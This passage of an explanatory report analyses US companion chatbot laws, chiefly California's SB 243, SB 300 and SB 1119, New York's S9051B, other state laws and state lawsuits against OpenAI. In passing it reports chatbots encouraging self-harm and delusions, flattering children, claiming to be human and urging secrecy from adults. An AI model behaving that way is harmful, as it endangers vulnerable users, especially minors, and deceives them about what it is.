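She would also have to prove that the missing reminders injured her, which might be hard if she usually dismissed them. If she had slept soundly and felt fine, she would probably recover nothing. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary explained that a user could sue over a missing notice only if its absence led to tangible harm.

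This is also the best reply to the industry's complaint that the bill would punish companies for "a glitch". TechNet's coalition wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law, partly so that companies could ask a regulator for guidance. The committee's staff expected actual damages to exceed $1,000 in almost any case that qualified, so the counting method should matter most when the injury is slight. SB 243 leaves other legal claims intact, so a family could still bring a product liability suit like Garcia's.

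### New York's earlier law

New York enacted a companion chatbot law on May 9, 2025, as part of its budget, and it took effect on November 5, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Padilla's office nevertheless called SB 243 the first law of its kind in the nation. SB 243 was the first such law with specific protections for minors, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out.

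AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) also requires a crisis protocol with referrals. Unlike California, New York requires notices for every user at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. In the example above, New York could therefore act without proof that the girl was hurt, but its companion law gives her family no right to sue.

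New York's law probably covers fewer products than California's, although it protects more users of the products it does cover. It applies only to systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a personal dialogue. It also excludes systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the maker of a general assistant has a better argument for exemption in New York than in California.

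### The bills signed alongside SB 243

On the day of the signing, the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025) presented SB 243 as part of a package of 16 bills. Four of the others deal with related problems:

- AB 489 prohibits chatbots from representing themselves as health care professionals. Newsom had signed it earlier.
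- AB 1043 requires operating system providers and app stores to supply signals of a user's age.
- AB 621 lets victims of deepfake pornography seek up to $250,000 per action from third parties who knowingly help distribute it.
- AB 316 prevents people who develop, alter or use AI from avoiding liability by arguing that it acted autonomously.

The announcement summarized the package without matching each measure to its bill, which may explain some of the confusion that followed. The Decoder's *California passes first U.S. law regulating AI companion chatbots* (2025) lists age verification, the ban on posing as medical professionals and the $250,000 deepfake penalty as parts of SB 243, but none of them is in the bill's text. Belanger's headline that day also mentions the deepfake penalty, which is part of AB 621.

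AB 1043 could still strengthen SB 243. A developer that receives an age signal legally has "actual knowledge" of the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal, according to *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a later bill to amend SB 243. An operator that received a signal that a user was a minor would find it hard to argue that it did not know.

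### The veto of AB 1064

Newsom vetoed Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of behavior such as encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, offering unsupervised therapy, or engaging in erotic interactions. The listed behavior also included putting validation of the user's beliefs ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. Newsday reported that the attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation.

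The Computer & Communications Industry Association led a coalition that asked for the veto (CCIA, 2025). It argued that the operator of a general-purpose model could comply only by excluding minors. For example, it said, if a model gave ordinary weight-loss tips to a teenager with an undisclosed eating disorder, the operator would be liable for encouraging the disorder. Newsom agreed that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, and said that adolescents needed to learn to use AI safely.

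The objection has some force, because a developer can make harmful replies rare but can hardly show that a language model is incapable of flattery. But AB 1064 borrowed New York's definition, which covers only systems that simulate a relationship, partly by asking unprompted questions about emotions. A company could perhaps have removed those features from minors' accounts and kept offering help with homework. Newsom did not discuss that possibility in his veto message. He also overstated SB 243 by crediting it with preventing chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors, when it only requires reasonable measures, mostly against images.

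Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". The disclosures Lima-Strong reviewed show about $500,000 in lobbying by four industry groups across many bills in the first half of 2025, plus about $60,000 in digital advertising. They don't cover the final months, when lobbying was probably heaviest, so they neither confirm nor refute the charge.

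Newsom promised in his veto message to work with legislators on another bill in 2026. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said the group would also try again that year, according to *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

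## Stricter companion chatbot laws in 2026

On January 5, 2026, four days after SB 243 took effect, Senator Padilla replaced the text of SB 300, his unrelated bill on political ethics, with amendments to SB 243. Later that year, California passed a much longer statute, and Connecticut, Oregon and New York each tried a measure that is not in SB 243.

### SB 300 and the duty to prevent

SB 300 would have deleted the words "reasonable measures" and "visual" from SB 243's rule on sexual content for known minors. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026), an operator would have had to prevent its chatbot from "producing or facilitating the exchange of" sexually explicit material of any kind.

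Removing the word "visual" would have extended the law to written role-play, which SB 243 arguably misses. Without the phrase "reasonable measures", an operator with a good filter would still have broken the law if one explicit message had reached a 14-year-old.

TechNet, the Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association called this "a de facto strict liability regime". They argued that a single failure could make a company liable no matter how many safeguards it had built, leaving it no better off than a company that had done nothing. They also told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that nobody had yet seen how SB 243 worked in practice.

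They described the bill's effect fairly. A language model's replies vary from one run to the next, so no operator can guarantee that a bad one will never appear. But strict liability is the ordinary rule for defective products, and it was Garcia's main theory against Character Technologies. A plaintiff would also have had to show an injury, so an operator would have owed no damages for a message that harmed nobody.

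The California pediatricians, who supported SB 300, mistakenly praised it for setting a "constructive knowledge" standard, under which a company could not ignore signs that a user was underage. The bill's official summary used that phrase, but its text said "actual knowledge", which is hardly different from the "knows" in SB 243.

The Senate passed SB 300 by 38 votes to 0 in January, and two Assembly committees approved it over the summer. On August 30 Assemblymember Aguiar-Curry had it moved to the inactive file, where it stayed without a final vote. The record doesn't include a reason, but the most likely one is SB 1119, a broader bill that deletes the paragraph SB 300 would have amended. Padilla shelved a parallel Assembly bill on the same day, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026).

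### Adam's Law

Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, along with 12 other bills on children's safety online. The law is named for Adam Raine. Padilla wrote it with Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose AB 1064 Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, and Buffy Wicks, who wrote the age-signal law AB 1043. The bill passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Adam's parents call it "a serious and much needed step forward" in the same piece. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which the Raines are suing, also supported it.

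The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces in its bill database, limits a child to one hour per session and two hours per day. Both limits are defaults that only a parent can change, and they stay on if no parent has linked an account. The text sets no minimum break between sessions, so the daily limit matters more. That limit covers only one operator's chatbots, so a teenager who reaches it could switch to another company's.

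Other defaults turn off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with looser rules on memory for users aged 16 and 17. Operators must also take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of conduct toward children. These include:

- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
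- discouraging the child from taking breaks or from telling an adult about a safety concern
- excessive flattery.

The phrase "reasonable measures" remained. SB 1119's rules on sexual content are broader than SB 243's because they cover text as well as images, but narrower because they cover only "obscene" matter and sexual abuse material. Obscenity is a narrower legal category than sexual explicitness. The clause on romantic interest probably covers much of the sexually explicit material that isn't obscene.

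When a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, the new law requires the operator either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a quick way to connect directly to a crisis line. Lecher writes that an operator that detects a threat of self-harm will have to alert the child's parents, but the law requires this, where practicable, only once the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The operator must then keep the relevant records for at least three years. This stops companies from deleting a child's last messages, which Garcia said she never got to read, but the law doesn't require companies to hand them over.

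Unlike SB 243, SB 1119 requires operators to determine users' ages, mainly from AB 1043's age signals, or give every user the protections meant for children.

### What a broken timer would cost

The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. In the earlier example, a 15-year-old talked to a companion for ten hours while a software fault blocked her reminders. Under SB 1119, she should have reached her limit after two hours. If the same fault disabled the timer for 2,000 children and a court found negligence, the penalty could reach $10 million.

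The girl's claim under SB 1119 would be weaker in some respects than under SB 243. She could recover the $1,800 her parents spent on treatment if she proved that the missing limit caused the panic attack. But SB 1119 lacks SB 243's minimum award of $1,000 per violation. A claim for financial harm must exceed $1,000, and a claim for emotional harm must involve serious distress. Families can sue over the crisis protocol, the default settings, the notices and the 14 kinds of conduct, but only prosecutors can pursue a failed age check under this law.

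### The amendments and the exemption from audits

In April an industry coalition opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, though the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) also calls the bill "an important step in the right direction". Legislators removed three provisions of earlier versions from the final text: a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, punitive damages for families, and a yearly public report by the attorney general on the audits.

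The requirement for independent audits, which was removed from SB 243 in 2025, stayed in this time. Operators must have their first audit by January 1, 2029, and another every two years after that. They must send the attorney general a summary, and the attorney general can demand the full report only "for cause".

Until 2032, however, companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit. That spares small developers an expensive process, but probably also exempts most dedicated companion apps. Character.AI's platform sold for little more than $32 million in its bankruptcy, so the app is very unlikely to have met the threshold. The audits will apply mainly to the makers of general assistants.

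SB 1119 may also leave a gap in protections for minors in the first half of 2027. It deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors without setting a date for the deletion, and California bills normally take effect on January 1, but most of the replacement duties don't begin until July 1. Unless another bill fills the gap, neither law would require operators to remind a 13-year-old to take a break during those six months. SB 243's suicide protocol would still apply.

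### The toy moratorium

On the same day, Newsom signed SB 867, which bans until January 1, 2031 the manufacture and sale of toys that contain companion chatbots. The bill's text, in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as a physical product for children under 16 to play with. The bill has no penalty of its own and relies on the provision in SB 243 that lets injured people sue.

Supporters of the bill also drew on the Florida lawsuit. Children Now's *SB 867* (2026), a fact sheet by a California advocacy group, opens with Sewell Setzer's death and his mother's legal action. His case is weak support for a rule about toys, since he was 14 and used a phone app. A better argument is that a moratorium does little harm while few such toys are on the market and nobody knows how small children respond to them.

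### Connecticut and Oregon

By September 1, 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists three states where the laws were already in effect (New York, California and Hawaii) and nine where they take effect in 2027 (Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington). California and New York have since added laws, but both were already on the list, so the count in December is at least twelve states.

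All twelve laws require disclosure that the user is talking to an AI and a crisis protocol with referrals. Most follow SB 243 in requiring reasonable measures to protect minors. Colorado and Georgia also require age estimation, though Georgia limits this requirement according to the risk of sexual content. Washington bars chatbots from claiming to anyone, including adults, that they are human.

Connecticut departs furthest from that model. It bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, used essentially the same test. Connecticut's law may go further, because her bill covered only systems that simulate a relationship, while Tobey and his colleagues describe the Connecticut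 law as covering any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction".

The law's effect depends on how courts read "foreseeable". If a listed reply counts as foreseeable whenever some prompt could produce it, hardly any general assistant is safe to offer to a teenager in Connecticut. If a company can show by testing that its safeguards make such replies very unlikely, the law works more like a strict requirement to take reasonable measures. A cautious company may block minors before courts settle the question.

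Oregon requires operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how a chatbot provides "additional intervention" for someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Under SB 243, the operator can respond to that person by showing the same hotline number again. Colorado and Georgia, like Oregon, require escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis, though neither state's law mentions clinical practice.

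Oregon's extra step addresses a weakness in laws that rely on referral. Those laws treat a crisis as a single message, but the parents described conversations that went on for months. However, a chatbot can escalate only if it detects the crisis, and in Common Sense Media's tests Meta's chatbot usually failed to respond appropriately even to plain references to suicide. In such conversations, the extra step might never begin.

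### New York's list of unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on October 28, 2026, saying there had been "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and leaves in place the state's 2025 AI companion law, which Hochul had publicized in an open letter to AI companies (WSHU, *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots*, 2025).

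The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors. Some involve dangerous output, such as sexually explicit material, content that promotes suicide, or encouragement to keep the conversations secret. Others create an illusion of friendship. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is alive or feels emotions, imply a personal or professional relationship, flatter the child, offer "personal opinions", or ask unprompted questions about the child's feelings. It also may not use personal information that the child disclosed in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. The attorney general can add features to the list by regulation.

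| | SB 243 (California, 2025) | SB 1119 (California, 2026) | S9051B (New York, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Systems capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | Same definition | Generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language |
| Main duty on harmful output to minors | Reasonable measures, mostly against sexual images | Reasonable measures against 14 kinds of conduct | No features of the twelve listed kinds |
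| Users of unknown age | No special duties | Determine age, or protect everyone as a child | No listed features until an age check shows the user is an adult |
| Public penalties | None specified | Up to $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child and violation | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Suits by families under the law | Yes | Yes, for actual harm | No provision |
| Start of main duties | January 1, 2026 | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

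New York's definition almost certainly covers general assistants. Efficiency, research and technical tools are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics, and ChatGPT can. An adult who declines an age check must therefore also receive the restricted version. Typing in an adult birth date is not enough, because operators may accept a user's stated age only when the user says they are a minor.

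New York's law treats a feature as unsafe if it generates a listed output "at any point" in a conversation, and the prohibition does not include the words "reasonable measures". This looks a lot like the flat duty that SB 300 failed to establish in California. An operator might argue that a single odd reply is not a "design feature", and *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Future of Privacy Forum has raised the same uncertainty. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, and could choose not to do so over a stray message. The remedies go well beyond fines. A court can order a company to give up its profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data, along with any algorithm trained on it. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) adds that a chatbot could be shut down.

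The best objection to the law is that its restriction on memory could put children at risk. In an example from the Future of Privacy Forum that Brinsa recounts, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may be barred from using what it knows to warn the child. The restriction has no exception for safety, whereas California's memory default exempts information necessary to keep a child safe. New York's attorney general can make rules to carry out the law, but probably cannot use them to add an exception the legislature left out.

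Business groups made the same complaint that had defeated AB 1064. The Business Council of New York State wrote that the bill "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, warned of limits on tutoring and homework help and raised First Amendment concerns. These predictions seem overstated for homework, since a chatbot can explain algebra without claiming to have feelings, but they are more plausible for praise. A sentence such as "I'm proud of you for telling me that" could be kindness or illegal flattery, and a company facing $25,000 per violation may make its chatbot cold to avoid the risk.

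### Google's drafting and federal pressure

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a supporter of S9051B, credited the bill to lawmakers, the attorney general and child-safety advocates, and "not the industry it regulates". Three months later, McQue (2026) reported in an NPR investigation, *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, that technology companies were trying to write safety rules that exempted some of their key products. This may explain why Haworth stressed who had written the bill.

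New York's 2025 law may not cover ChatGPT, because it exempts tools designed mainly for efficiency or research. The 2026 law almost certainly does, because it exempts such tools only if they can do nothing else. A small change in an exemption's wording can therefore determine whether a law covers conversations like Adam Raine's.

The states also face opposition from President Trump, who has warned them not to regulate AI, according to Levy. In late October 2026, Levy described Congress as doing little on the subject. That description came exactly a year after Belanger's article on the GUARD Act, the Senate bill to keep companion chatbots away from minors, and suggests that the bill had not become law. Trump's warning does not override state statutes; only an act of Congress, valid federal rules or a court ruling could do that. Still, legislators in California and New York seem to have prepared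 for a legal challenge, since both SB 1119 and S9051B provide that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

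Levy says the suit rests on the states' consumer protection laws, which broadly forbid deceptive and unfair business practices. These laws already apply, while most of the new chatbot laws start in 2027. A state suing under consumer protection law also does not have to prove that ChatGPT is a "companion". Such suits can lead to large payments. CalMatters reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $17 billion and change its products to settle the states' claims that it had knowingly damaged teenagers' mental health.

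There has been less time to test SB 243. In opposing SB 300, TechNet and its allies wrote that nobody had yet "fully implemented, interpreted, or enforced" SB 243. They meant this as a reason to leave the law unchanged, but it also means that other legislatures copied SB 243 before anyone knew whether it worked.
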